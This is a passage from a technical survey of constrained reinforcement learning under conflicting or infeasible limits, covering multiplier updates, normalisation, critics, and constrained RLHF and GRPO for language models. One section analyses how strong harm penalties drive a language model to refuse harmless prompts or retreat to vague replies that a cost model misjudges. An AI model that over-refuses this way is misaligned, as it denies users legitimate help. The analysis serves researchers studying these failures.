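The table gives all violations in the original units. The actions, the harms and the designer's intentions are the same in every row, so the ethical content of the task is also the same. Yet in the last row the agent almost meets limit 1, and nearly all of the violation is of limit 2.

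A change of units has such a large effect because it scales both the rate at which λ_1 rises and the cost that λ_1 multiplies. In the finer units, action A incurs 10 units of cost 1 and the limit is 3. The violation is ten times as large, so λ_1 rises ten times as fast, and each unit of λ_1 multiplies a cost that is also ten times as large. The weight on the original violation therefore grows a hundred times as fast. Logging a delay in milliseconds instead of seconds raises its weight by a factor of a million, unless someone adjusts the step size to match.

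The size of the reward does not change the eventual split. If A earned 20 instead of 2, the agent would choose A for the first 286 rounds instead of the first 29, then approach the same split. Multiplier normalisation does not change the split either, because it rescales all the weights together.

A cap on the multipliers does change the outcome. If neither multiplier may exceed 10, λ_1 reaches the cap first, because the reward favours A and this keeps λ_1 about 2 above λ_2. λ_2 then hovers near 8, and the agent chooses A in seven rounds out of ten. On average it meets limit 2 and exceeds limit 1 by 0.4. Capped multipliers act as a fixed penalty on each unit of violation. When the two penalties are equal, every split of the violation gives the same total penalty, so the reward determines which limit is exceeded. With cost 1 in the finer units, the same cap has the opposite result, and the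 agent meets limit 1 and exceeds limit 2 by 0.4.

Lu and colleagues use a gentler method that shrinks each multiplier slightly at every update. In the infeasible example, which their guarantees do not cover, a shrinkage strength of 0.01 would make the multipliers settle near 21 and 19, and the violations near 0.21 and 0.19. The units still affect where the multipliers settle, but the step sizes no longer do, because they scale the growth and the shrinkage equally.

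Chan and colleagues use the sensitivity to weights to control how the backlog is split. They choose a split and work out which weights produce it, provided the split is achievable. In the two-action example, a designer who wanted violations of 0.1 and 0.3 would set η_1 to three times η_2. This only works for a designer who already suspects that the limits conflict, and most designers choose step sizes to keep training stable.

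### The least-violation theorem

Optimisation theory has a better-known result of this kind for the augmented Lagrangian method, a variant of the primal-dual method that also penalises the square of each violation. For a limit with violation v_i, the penalty is

[max(0, λ_i + r v_i)² − λ_i²] / (2r),

where r > 0 sets its strength. After each round, the method updates λ_i to max(0, λ_i + r v_i), so r is also the step size.

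Dai and Zhang (2021), in *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization*, analyse the case where no solution satisfies the constraints. Each candidate solution has a shift, the list of amounts by which the constraints would have to move for the candidate to satisfy them. They prove that the multipliers diverge but the shifts converge to the smallest possible shift. The length of the shift never increases from one round to the next.

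In the example with r = 1, the agent chooses p = 1, 1 and 0.9 in the first three rounds. It reaches p = 0.5 in the fourth round and stays there, although each multiplier rises by 0.2 in every later round. The squared penalty stops the agent from switching between A and B because it makes an intermediate p better than either extreme.

Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, object that Dai and Zhang's assumptions often fail even in simple problems. They prove convergence under milder assumptions and show that the solutions approach the best objective value among points with the least violation. Their version also allows some constraints to hold exactly while others are violated. This suits a finite CMDP written in terms of occupancy measures, because the equations that balance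 the flow between states describe the environment and must hold exactly. The set of occupancy measures is also bounded, so the remaining obstacle, solutions diverging to infinity, cannot arise.

In these theorems, the "least" violation is the one with the smallest Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared shifts. This assumes that the violations are in units that make it sensible to add their squares. In the finer units of the table's last row, the least violation would be 0.004 and 0.396. Both papers state their results for spaces in which any positive weights on the squares define a valid length. The theorems therefore hold for every choice of weights, but the least violation depends on that choice, and the theorems do not determine which weights to use.

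### Why deep learning makes the outcome harder to predict

In the convex case, the long-run split does not depend on where training starts. If λ_2 starts at 50 and λ_1 at zero, the agent chooses A for about 520 rounds, after which the usual alternation begins. A neural policy may not recover as easily from those 520 rounds. If a policy with a standard softmax output has learned to choose A with probability 0.999, the gradient that would move it back towards B is about 250 times weaker than at 0.5, and the agent rarely tries B. The random seed determines which behaviours the agent tries early on, so it matters for the same reason.

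The derivation also assumes that the agent finds the best policy in every round. Andrews and colleagues allow approximate solutions, but most of their results require the errors to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, which can't be guaranteed for a neural network. Errors are also unlikely to affect all costs equally. An agent that uses energy at every step gets constant feedback about energy, but if it collides only once in a thousand episodes, it gets very little feedback about collisions. In the convex case, a rising multiplier makes up for slow progress on a cost. With sampled data, it also amplifies the noise in that cost, so the agent may continue to exceed the limit that is harder to learn, even when the formula predicts an equal split.

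The effective step sizes may also change during training. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a developer who updates the multipliers with it has no fixed η_i to put into the formula.

Correlated costs shift the result even in the convex case. Suppose the designer adds a third limit on a cost that always equals cost 1, perhaps because two teams log the same harm under different names. The agent then minimises 2v_1² + v_2², so v_1 falls from 0.2 to 0.13 and v_2 rises from 0.2 to 0.27. Costs that overlap only partly have a weaker effect that is harder to notice.

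Cycling can matter more than any of these. The figures in the table are averages over many rounds. With equal step sizes, the agent under the plain update alternates between A, which exceeds limit 1 by 0.7 and stays 0.3 under limit 2, and B, which exceeds limit 2 by 0.7 and stays 0.3 under limit 1. The agent exceeds each limit by 0.2 on average, but no single round comes close to this average on both limits. A run of 1,000 rounds ends on B and a run of 1,001 ends on A, so the limit that the deployed policy breaks depends on when training stops.

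A mixture of all the policies from training would reproduce the averages, but Lu and colleagues consider it impractical because a developer would have to store every policy. Any single policy drawn from the mixture may also violate the constraints significantly. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues instead give the policy the current multipliers as an extra input and keep updating them during deployment, so one policy produces the whole cycle. They prove that the agent's actions then follow the optimal policy. If the limits are infeasible, however, the multipliers would eventually grow beyond any value the policy was trained on.

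### Is least squares a reasonable default?

If the agent must break some limits, least squares is a defensible way to split the violations, provided the designer has put the costs in comparable units and accepts the rule's properties. It gives one definite answer, with no violations when the limits are feasible. No other policy reduces one violation without increasing another. The rule also favors two moderate violations over one large one, which many people would endorse for pollution or delays.

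Putting the costs in comparable units is hard. If cost 1 counts injuries and cost 2 counts kilowatt-hours, the sum of squared violations contains an exchange rate between injuries and electricity, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Dividing each violation by its limit removes the units but gives strict limits much more weight. With limits of 0.1 and 0.3 in the example, minimizing the sum of squares gives violations of 0.3 each without the division, and 0.06 and 0.54 with it. The division is also undefined for a limit of zero, which is common for the most serious harms.

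Squaring the violations also implies that small ones hardly matter, which is wrong for some thresholds. If both limits in the example are legal maximums, exceeding each by 0.2 breaks two laws, while p = 0.3 or p = 0.7 breaks only one. Ranking the limits explicitly would determine which of those two policies to use, but least squares rules out both.

Chan and colleagues have an easier problem because all their backlogs are counted in jobs, but they still find no single definition of fairness. They mention max-min fairness, which helps whoever is worst off, and proportional fairness, which allocates service according to expected need. Their own criterion is a set of proportions that the operator chooses. They also warn that under MaxWeight a heavily overloaded queue takes service away from the others.

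Cost limits have the same weakness. If the designer in the example tightens d_1 from 0.3 to 0.1, the least-squares policy moves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.4. The average of cost 1 falls by 0.1, and the violation of limit 2 rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A team that wants a lower cost 1 can therefore get it by demanding a limit it knows is unrealistic, leaving whoever set limit 2 with a larger violation.

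## Training experiments with impossible or crowded constraints

The clearest training experiments on these failures come from Roy and colleagues, who worked with the game company Ubisoft on getting game characters to follow a designer's rules. Most of their agents learned in Arena, a small simulated world where an agent moves, turns, jumps and recharges its energy on the way to a goal. In one experiment, no policy can meet the limit. In another, a policy exists that meets all five limits and reaches the goal, but the agent fails to find it.

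### An agent told never to touch the ground

For the first 7.5 million training steps, the agent had to stay off the ground entirely, which is impossible in Arena. For the last 2.5 million, the limit was feasible. Roy and colleagues designed this run to imitate a behaviour that takes an agent a very long time to discover, but it also serves as a test of an impossible limit.

With the plain update, the multiplier kept rising, as the proof implies. Eventually the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. Roy and colleagues attribute this to policy updates that grew with the multiplier.

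This happened even though the implementation uses separate critics for the reward and each cost, so a growing multiplier does not directly enlarge the values any critic predicts. The damage must have come through the policy. One possible cause is the entropy bonus, which soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm used, adds to every critic's target and which rewards the policy for staying random. This bonus becomes a large penalty if huge updates make the policy nearly deterministic. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

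A multiplier that has climbed for a long time takes a long time to come down, which control engineers call integral windup. Under the plain update, the last 2.5 million steps could undo the multiplier's growth over the first 7.5 million only if the slack were three times as large as the violation had been. An impossible limit set by mistake can therefore distort training long after someone corrects it.

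### Multiplier normalisation

Roy and colleagues' remedy is to compute the multipliers with a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive weights with a fixed sum:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a_0) + Σ_j exp(z_j)).

Training adjusts the logits z_k instead of the multipliers λ_k. The constant a_0 belongs to the reward, whose weight is λ_0 = 1 − Σ λ_k. In the run with the impossible limit, the multiplier and the critics' losses stayed bounded.

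Bounded multipliers do not guarantee that the agent learns its task, because the weight on reward can still go to zero, at a rate that depends on how the logits are updated. If each logit rises by η times the violation, as a plain multiplier would, then in the two-action example with both limits at 0.3, a_0 = 0 and η = 0.1, each logit rises by about 0.02 a round in the long run. The multipliers depend on the exponentials of the logits, so the reward's weight shrinks exponentially. After 1,000 rounds it is below one in a billion, compared with 2.4% under plain multipliers.

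This update also changes which limit the agent violates. The agent keeps switching between A and B only while the two penalties stay nearly balanced. Because the penalties are exponentials, they stay balanced only if both logits rise at the same rate, which requires equal average violations. In general, the update is the multiplicative-weights method from game theory. With small steps it minimises the largest violation, whereas the plain update minimises the sum of squared violations.

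Equalising the violations reduces the effect of some accidental differences in how costs are recorded. If two teams log cost 1 under different names, the equalised violations stay at 0.2 each, instead of moving to 0.13 and 0.27. If cost 1 is measured in units ten times finer, equalising gives 0.036 and 0.364, instead of 0.004 and 0.396. But an agent that minimises the largest violation will accept a big increase in a smaller one, up to the size of the largest, to get a tiny reduction in the largest. That is hard to defend when the smaller violation is of a limit on the injury rate.

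The algorithm in Roy and colleagues' appendix multiplies the raw violation by λ_k(1 − λ_k), because it uses the gradient of λ_k times the violation with respect to z_k. When a single limit is impossible, its λ_k approaches 1 and this factor approaches zero. The weight on reward then shrinks only in proportion to 1/t after t updates, the same long-run rate as using the plain update and dividing by 1 + λ.

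Two conflicting limits remove this protection. Both multipliers approach ½, so the factor stays near ¼. The reward's weight again shrinks exponentially, at about a quarter of the earlier rate, and in the example about 0.3% of it is left after 1,000 rounds. One impossible limit is therefore a milder test of normalisation than two conflicting limits.

These rates assume ordinary gradient steps, but Roy and colleagues use Adam. Adam rescales its steps, which speeds up a logit whose gradient has become small, so the weight on reward falls faster than 1/t even with only one impossible limit. The rescaling also keeps a cost's units from affecting how fast its logit moves. It makes the speed depend on noise instead, so if two costs have the same average violation, the one with noisier measurements gets smaller steps.

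### A guaranteed share for the reward

Other versions of normalisation set a minimum weight for the objective. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained robots to minimise a cost such as control effort while earning at least a set amount of reward. The multiplier applies to the reward requirement, so a large multiplier could make the cost negligible. They capped the multiplier's logarithm so that the cost always kept a small minimum weight ε.

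Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, go much further and reserve at least half of the total weight for reward. They also keep the multipliers at zero until the agent succeeds in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes. Their wheeled robot had to reach a target without turning back and forth on the spot, turning more than 180 degrees, or turning when the way to the target was clear. The robot succeeded in about 95% of episodes, compared with 87% for one trained without these constraints, and the forbidden behaviours almost disappeared. Standard Lagrangian training reduced the violations but did not reach a high success rate.

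All three rules forbid wasted movement, so following them helps with the task, and a modest penalty is enough. In other tasks, guaranteeing half of the weight to reward could make a feasible limit unenforceable, because it caps the sum of the plain multipliers at 1. In the two-action example with only the limit d_1 = 0.3, the correct multiplier is 2, so under this cap the agent would choose A every time and exceed the limit by 0.7. Halving the reward would lower the correct multiplier to 1, so whether the guarantee is harmless depends on the scale of the reward.

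### Five limits that one policy can meet

Roy and colleagues ran an experiment with five limits, each set as a share of the agent's time. The agent could spend at most 10% of its time looking away from a marker, 40% off the ground, and 1% each in lava, above a set speed and below a minimum energy level. With any one of these limits alone, it learned within 3 million steps to reach the goal while staying within the limit. Some limits, such as the one on time off the ground, made the task only a little harder, while the limit on lava made it much harder.

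After 10 million training steps with all five rules, the agent obeyed every rule but failed the navigation task completely. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking a rule.

The limits were jointly feasible. When Roy and colleagues added a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, the agent satisfied all five rules and reached the goal. The training log of the failed run should also differ from that of a run with infeasible limits. In the failed run, every cost is within its limit, so nothing pushes the multipliers up, and the only sign of trouble is the low return.

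The same evidence shows that good policies existed for the grid searches over fixed penalty weights, because the 343 runs that all failed used three of the same five rules with the same thresholds. The searches covered weights from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the reward, and the largest search used about a billion training steps. Two of the 49 runs with two requirements worked, one with weights of 0.1 and 2 and the other with weights of 0.25 and 1. These results show how hard it is to find good weights, but they aren't evidence that the requirements conflict.

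A success requirement by itself gives the agent little guidance, because the agent only gets credit when it reaches the goal. The ordinary reward also pays small amounts for getting closer. Roy and colleagues therefore lend the success requirement's multiplier to the reward, which then has the weight

max(λ_0, λ_success).

While the agent keeps failing, λ_success rises and the reward gains influence even though λ_0 is close to zero. Once the agent meets all the requirements, λ_0 takes over and the agent keeps improving its return. This is called a bootstrap constraint. The agent learned much faster with it than with the success requirement alone. In a larger world with buildings, lava and jump-pads, an agent with four rules and a bootstrap constraint learned to do the task and obey the rules, although this took up to 50 million steps.

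A bootstrap constraint helps when success is compatible with the other limits, but it adds another conflict if those limits already conflict. Take the two-action example with both limits at 0.3, and suppose that "success" means choosing A at least 99% of the time. If the logits rise with the raw violations, the agent equalises the violations of limit 1 and the success requirement by choosing A 64.5% of the time instead of 50%. The violation of limit 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.345, and that of limit 2 falls to 0.055. Reward still influences training, but how much depends on the 99% figure, which the designer probably chose without a conflict in mind.

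### Oscillation when the limit is within reach

Most experiments on multipliers use limits that the agent can meet. Spoor and colleagues studied four simulated navigation tasks (Circle1, Goal1, Button1 and Push1), each with a cost limit of 25. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ and plotted the final return and cost, averaged over 10 random seeds, against λ. They call this plot a λ-profile.

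The best fixed multiplier is the one where the cost curve crosses the limit. The return drops above this value, and only multipliers close to it give high returns. The crossing point rose with difficulty from Circle1 to Goal1 to Button1 but fell for Push1, the hardest task, so one task was a poor guide to the next.

On Button1 and Push1, the automatic update earned a higher return than the best fixed multiplier. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the automatic multiplier starting near zero, which lets the agent learn to earn reward before it learns to reduce its cost. An agent with a fixed multiplier is cautious from the beginning. Corsi and colleagues use a delayed start to produce the same effect deliberately.

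The automatic update also makes λ oscillate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) attributes this to the multiplier acting as an integral controller, which responds to accumulated error and so lags behind the current error. This lag keeps the two-action agent over the limit for its first 29 rounds.

PID control, a standard technique in engineering, adds two faster responses:

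λ = max(0, K_P v + K_I I + K_D D).

Here v is the current violation, I is the accumulated violation and D is the latest increase in cost. The plain update is the special case where K_I = η and the other two gains are zero. Spoor and colleagues tested the gains K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0 with 6 seeds. The last two columns below give the share of training steps with a cost above the limit, counted from when the agent first reached the limit.

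| Task | Best return, plain | Best return, PID | Over the limit, plain | Over the limit, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 18.76 | limit never reached | 47.3% | limit never reached |
| Button1 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

PID control made the multiplier steadier on every task but made violations less frequent on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning and acknowledge that they tried only one setting.

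That setting may explain the failure on Goal1 by making the multiplier grow too slowly. The plain update used η = 0.035, which is 350 times the integral gain in the PID runs. If Goal1 needs a multiplier of about 5 and the agent starts 25 over the limit, the integral term needs at least 2,000 updates to reach that multiplier, or 40 million steps at one update per 20,000-step epoch. The limit was feasible, because the plain update reached it.

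*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reduces the lag with an extra correction that applies only while the agent is over the limit. The correction is stronger where the cost responds weakly to policy changes and weaker where a large step would overshoot. On navigation and locomotion tasks, CSPO brought agents back under the limit faster than the comparison methods.

Their convergence analysis assumes the Slater condition and caps the multiplier. If the limit is impossible to meet, the correction could itself cause instability. As the agent approaches its lowest achievable cost, the cost's gradient goes to zero but the violation does not, so the formula produces ever larger steps. Their implementation clips the strength of the correction, which would limit the problem but not remove it.

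### One critic or several

The critic's design matters more when training with several limits. A mixed critic predicts the reward and penalties combined, so its target drifts as each multiplier changes. *Why Dedicated Critics*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proves that this drift biases the mixed critic and that separate critics for the reward and each constraint avoid the bias. In its power-system simulations, agents satisfied the constraints with separate critics but not with a mixed one.

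The drift should fade as the multipliers settle if the limits are feasible, but it continues throughout training if the limits conflict. In the two-action example, each plain multiplier rises by about 0.02 a round, so a mixed critic that is 50 rounds out of date underestimates both penalties by about 1, which is half the reward for A. The two errors cancel when the agent compares A with B only if the critic is equally out of date on both. If the agent has rarely tried B lately, the critic's estimate for B is older and makes B look better than it is.

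*Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (Huang, Yang and Wang, 2026) tests separate critics on shared batteries in a simulated electricity network, where solar panels raise the voltage during the day and car charging lowers it at night. One critic predicts the economic return, and three others predict the size of voltage violations, the number of voltage violations and the overloading of lines. The method reduced the main measure of voltage violations by up to 80.5% compared with the alternatives. However, it also includes a new way of representing the network's layout and physics, so the separate critics do not account for the whole improvement. Because two of the three costs measure voltage, the plain update would give voltage more weight than line loading if these limits conflicted, just as it gives more weight to a cost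 logged twice.

Separate critics can still be inaccurate. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that standard critics usually have large biases, which make constraints hard to satisfy. In its robot tests, each critic predicts 25 quantiles of the future total and averages them, which reduces the bias.

### A separate multiplier for each state

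Two studies of state-wise multipliers reach different conclusions about oscillation. Bohez and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.5 metres per second or faster while using little power. With a single multiplier, the robot swung between walking too slowly and too fast. With a network that outputs a multiplier for each state, the robot stayed closer to the target speed and used slightly less power.

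Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, found that such networks oscillate severely when updated with plain gradient steps. They explain that raising the multiplier at a dangerous state also raises it at safe states nearby. Later training can also erase the penalty at a dangerous state that the policy has stopped visiting. The two studies may have reached different results because they used different tasks. The walking task requires the same speed in every state, while most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks have dangerous areas with sharp boundaries.

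The method adds the squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian, which responds to a violation immediately. It also changes how the network learns. For each state, the program calculates the value that the plain update would have produced, max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)), where F(s) is the expected future cost and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty, and trains the network to match it. Over eight tasks with five seeds each, this gave the best overall combination of return and cost among eight methods. Restoring the gradient steps while keeping the squared penalty made the oscillations worse.

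Zhang and colleagues also mapped the multipliers around obstacles. At high speeds, the network trained with gradient steps gave high values almost everywhere and barely distinguished safe areas from dangerous ones. This weakens the diagnostic in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, which takes a very high multiplier to mean that no policy is safe from that state. The maps from Zhang and colleagues' own method distinguished the areas better, but their convergence proof does not cover states with no safe policy. The proof relies on the multipliers never moving further from an optimal solution, and those states have no finite solution.

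Training can succeed even if the agent cannot earn the required reward in a few states. Bohez and colleagues point out that a pendulum cannot earn it while swinging up. The same is true in their cart-pole task while the cart swings the pole upright. Over whole episodes, the constrained agent earned an average reward of 0.891 per step, close to the required 0.9 and to the 0.885 earned by an agent trained on reward alone. It also reduced the control penalty from 1.918 to 0.302. The swing-up phase lasts only about two seconds, and the cap on the multiplier limits how much this phase can distort learning in the rest of the episode.

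### Telling a slow limit from an impossible one

Experiments with feasible limits measure oscillation, overshoot and sensitivity to settings. They cannot show how an agent behaves when its limits conflict, because the multipliers in a feasible problem can settle at finite values. Roy and colleagues' run comes closest, but it involves one limit that is impossible to meet by itself. None of these experiments uses limits that an agent can meet individually but provably cannot meet together.

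An engineer with a climbing multiplier therefore has to work out which case applies, and can start by estimating how many updates the multiplier needs. The estimate is a plausible multiplier value divided by the product of the step size and the typical violation. If the run was shorter than that, as the PID runs on Goal1 may have been, its failure is weak evidence that the cost limit is infeasible.

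After that, the violation is more informative than the multiplier. If the limit can be met but takes a long time to reach, the violation should shrink as the penalty grows. If the limit is impossible, the violation levels off above zero while the penalty keeps growing. The difference can be hard to see in a single run because λ and the policy change together. A coarse λ-profile makes it clearer. To build one, the engineer trains separate agents with fixed multipliers of, say, 1, 10 and 100. If the cost falls below the limit as the multiplier increases, the limit is feasible. If the cost flattens out above the limit, a larger penalty is unlikely to help. With several limits, the engineer can scale all the multipliers up together and track the same weighted sum of costs as in the test for a conflict.

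A flat curve can also mean that the agent has not discovered the right behaviour, which is the case Roy and colleagues wanted to reproduce. Raising the penalty does not help an agent that has never tried the behaviour it needs. Loosening the limit and then tightening it in stages can help, because each stage starts from a policy that nearly meets the next limit. If the agent eventually meets the original limit, that limit was feasible but slow to reach. If several seeds get stuck at about the same cost, that cost is probably close to the lowest achievable one.

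If one policy meets every limit in enough test episodes to rule out luck, the limits are feasible, no matter how many other runs have failed. Proving that limits are infeasible takes an exact solution or an argument from physics.

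## Language-model training under several constraints

The method carries over to language models with few changes. The prompt x is the state and the complete response y is the action, so each episode has one decision. A reward model scores how helpful a response is, and one or more cost models score how harmful it is. Both kinds of model are neural networks trained on human judgements about pairs of responses. A KL penalty of strength β keeps the trained model close to the reference policy π_ref, the already fluent model that training starts from.

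### The best policy for fixed multipliers

With several costs and fixed multipliers, training maximises the following for each prompt:

E_π[r(y) − Σ λ_i c_i(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Let S(y) = r(y) − Σ λ_i c_i(y) be the penalised score, and define the policy

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(S(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives S(y) = β log(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

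β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π_λ is the unique best policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) both build on this formula. A real language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z, so training only approximates π_λ.

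Each time the multipliers widen the gap between two responses' penalties by β, the odds of the more heavily penalized response against the other fall by a factor of about 2.7. As the multipliers grow in a direction w, nearly all the probability for each prompt therefore moves to the response with the lowest w-weighted cost. If the only cost is harm and the cost model scores refusals as safest, the language model learns to refuse. With a large enough multiplier, it refuses even harmless prompts where a refusal scores only slightly better than an answer.

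A developer might respond by adding a limit on refusals. If the model can only answer or refuse, this is the two-action example again, with answering as A (reward 2), refusing as B (reward 0) and limits of 0.3 on both costs. The limits still conflict if the model can also give a vague reply that earns a reward of 0.5 and scores 0.4 on both costs. The two costs sum to 1 for answering, 1 for refusing and 0.8 for the vague reply, while the limits sum to 0.6. If the starting model answers 60% of the time, refuses 39% and gives the vague reply 1%, then with β = 1 and equal multipliers, the best policy is as follows.

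| Both multipliers | Answer | Refusal | Vague reply | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6% | 8.1% | 0.3% | 0.26 |
| 20 | 77.5% | 6.8% | 15.7% | 0.51 |
| 40 | 8.2% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 3.92 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 4.58 |

The KL penalty slows this drift but cannot stop it, because β stays fixed while the multipliers grow. The divergence levels off near 4.6 only because the starting model gave the vague reply 1% of the time. For a reply with a starting probability of one in a million, it would level off at 13.8. A cost model is also least reliable on unusual responses, since it learned from ordinary text, so the response with the lowest score may be one that the cost model gets wrong.

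The formula also gives a local measure of conflict between costs, based on derivatives that Latham and Moharrami calculate. Raising λ_i changes the average of cost j at the rate −Cov(c_i, c_j)/β, where the covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. Raising a multiplier therefore never raises its own cost, and it has no effect once the model's responses to each prompt all have the same value of that cost. If two costs have a negative covariance, raising the multiplier on one increases the other. A developer can estimate the covariance from samples of the current model. A negative value shows that the costs conflict near that model, but not that the limits are infeasible.

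### Two early methods

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) added cost limits to language-model training from human feedback. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harm, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Rankings alone can't set a zero point for the cost model, because adding the same number to every score leaves the rankings unchanged. The safety labels set the zero point, so that harmful responses score above zero and safe ones below.

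Dai and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters over three rounds, reducing its share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harm as well as the adaptive multiplier. Their method sets one limit on one cost, which avoids conflicts between limits on different harms but gives a developer no control over which of the 14 kinds of harm remain. Because it is hard to guarantee through reinforcement learning that every response is safe, the limit applies to the average score, so nine responses that score −2 can make up for one that scores 10.

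In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to continue everyday conversations under two constraints. They scored each reply on how closely its wording matched a human's and on whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. Their two best methods rewarded closeness to the starting model and required both scores to reach thresholds. They set these thresholds at proxy points, beyond which a higher score no longer means better text.

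They kept the multipliers bounded by passing each one through a sigmoid function, which gives a weight σ(μ_i) between 0 and 1. With N constraints, the reward has weight N − Σ σ(μ_i). For constraints that require an exact value, they used tanh instead, which allows weights down to −1, so training can also lower a score. They updated the multipliers with little or no momentum, because otherwise a weight could stay high long after the model had met its constraint.

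If no policy can reach the thresholds, all these weights go to 1 and the weight on the reward, which in this design is the KL term, goes to zero. Nothing then holds the model near its starting point. Moskovitz and colleagues saw the same pattern when they raised the thresholds by 10%. The KL term stopped affecting training, the scores rose past the point where they were useful, and the evaluation score fell. This doesn't establish that the higher thresholds were unreachable. If they had been, the bounded weights would have become a fixed penalty, like capped multipliers.

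### Constrained GRPO

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a critic. The model generates a group of responses to each prompt. The training program scores each response, subtracts the group's mean score, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

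With several scores, a developer can combine them before this normalisation or after it. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the order matters. Suppose the program first combines reward and costs into S = λ_R R − Σ λ_k C_k and then normalises S. In terms of the separately normalised scores, the weight on score j is

λ_j σ_j / σ_S,

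where σ_j is the standard deviation of score j within the group and σ_S is that of the combined score. Since σ_S depends on all the multipliers, changing one of them changes the weight on every score.

The shared denominator preserves the ratios between weights within a group, but it distorts the weighting across groups. A larger multiplier on one cost increases σ_S in the groups where that cost varies, which reduces the reward's influence there relative to other groups. If only one score varies in a group, σ_S equals λ_j σ_j, and the weight on that score is 1 however small its multiplier is. For example, if all eight attempts at a task fail and only one touches lava, a multiplier of 0.01 on lava has the same effect in that group as a multiplier of 1.

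Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each score separately before combining them, so score j has weight λ_j wherever that score varies. They also use Roy and colleagues' softmax, so raising one multiplier still reduces the others' share.

The first test was a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal. Lava covered 20% of the tiles, and the battery lost 5% of its charge at each step. The agent could spend at most 1% of its time on lava and 1% with its battery below 10%. Over 512,000 training episodes and five random seeds, combining the scores first drove both rates almost to zero, well below their limits, even though the multipliers stayed small. Normalising first made training steadier and let both rates rise towards their limits, which made the goal easier to reach. In runs with fixed weights, combining the scores first nearly eliminated visits to lava even at the smallest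 lava weight tested, 0.01. Groups in which every attempt has the same outcome would produce this effect, and such groups are common when the agent earns a reward only at the goal.

The second test used the driving benchmark NAVSIM-v2 and a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The reward covered progress and comfort. The three constraints were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. The table shows results on real test scenes, including those of a standard Lagrangian method with learned critics.

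| Method | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Right direction | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO, combining first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| GRPO, normalising first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| Lagrangian with critics | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.721 | 0.737 |

On harder, synthetic scenes, the constrained method with critics scored 0.536 overall, slightly ahead of the other two constrained methods' best score of 0.516. The third method scored 0.436. None of the methods met all three 99% targets on the test scenes.

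The training curves show that a feasible target can look infeasible. When the program combined the scores before normalising them, the model never reached the 99% target for the drivable area during training, although that constraint's multiplier rose almost to its maximum of 1. The same model reached the target when the scores were normalised separately. In the combined-score run, the model also kept improving its progress score even though the reward's weight was close to zero. This fits the extreme case above. In any scene where all 16 sampled trajectories stay in the drivable area and meet the other constraints, only the reward varies, so it gets full weight.

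After about 2,500 steps, the run with separate normalisation satisfied the drivable-area constraint, but more of its trajectories caused collisions than before, and the collision multiplier rose sharply. The limits may still be compatible, since a change in emphasis during learning can produce the same pattern.

The third test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers. The constraints required the right format and a whole-number answer 99% of the time, and a minimum share of correct answers. Girgis and colleagues set the accuracy threshold according to model size, because a threshold too high for a small model can make the problem infeasible.

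| Model size (parameters) | Required correct | Test result, combining first | Test result, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

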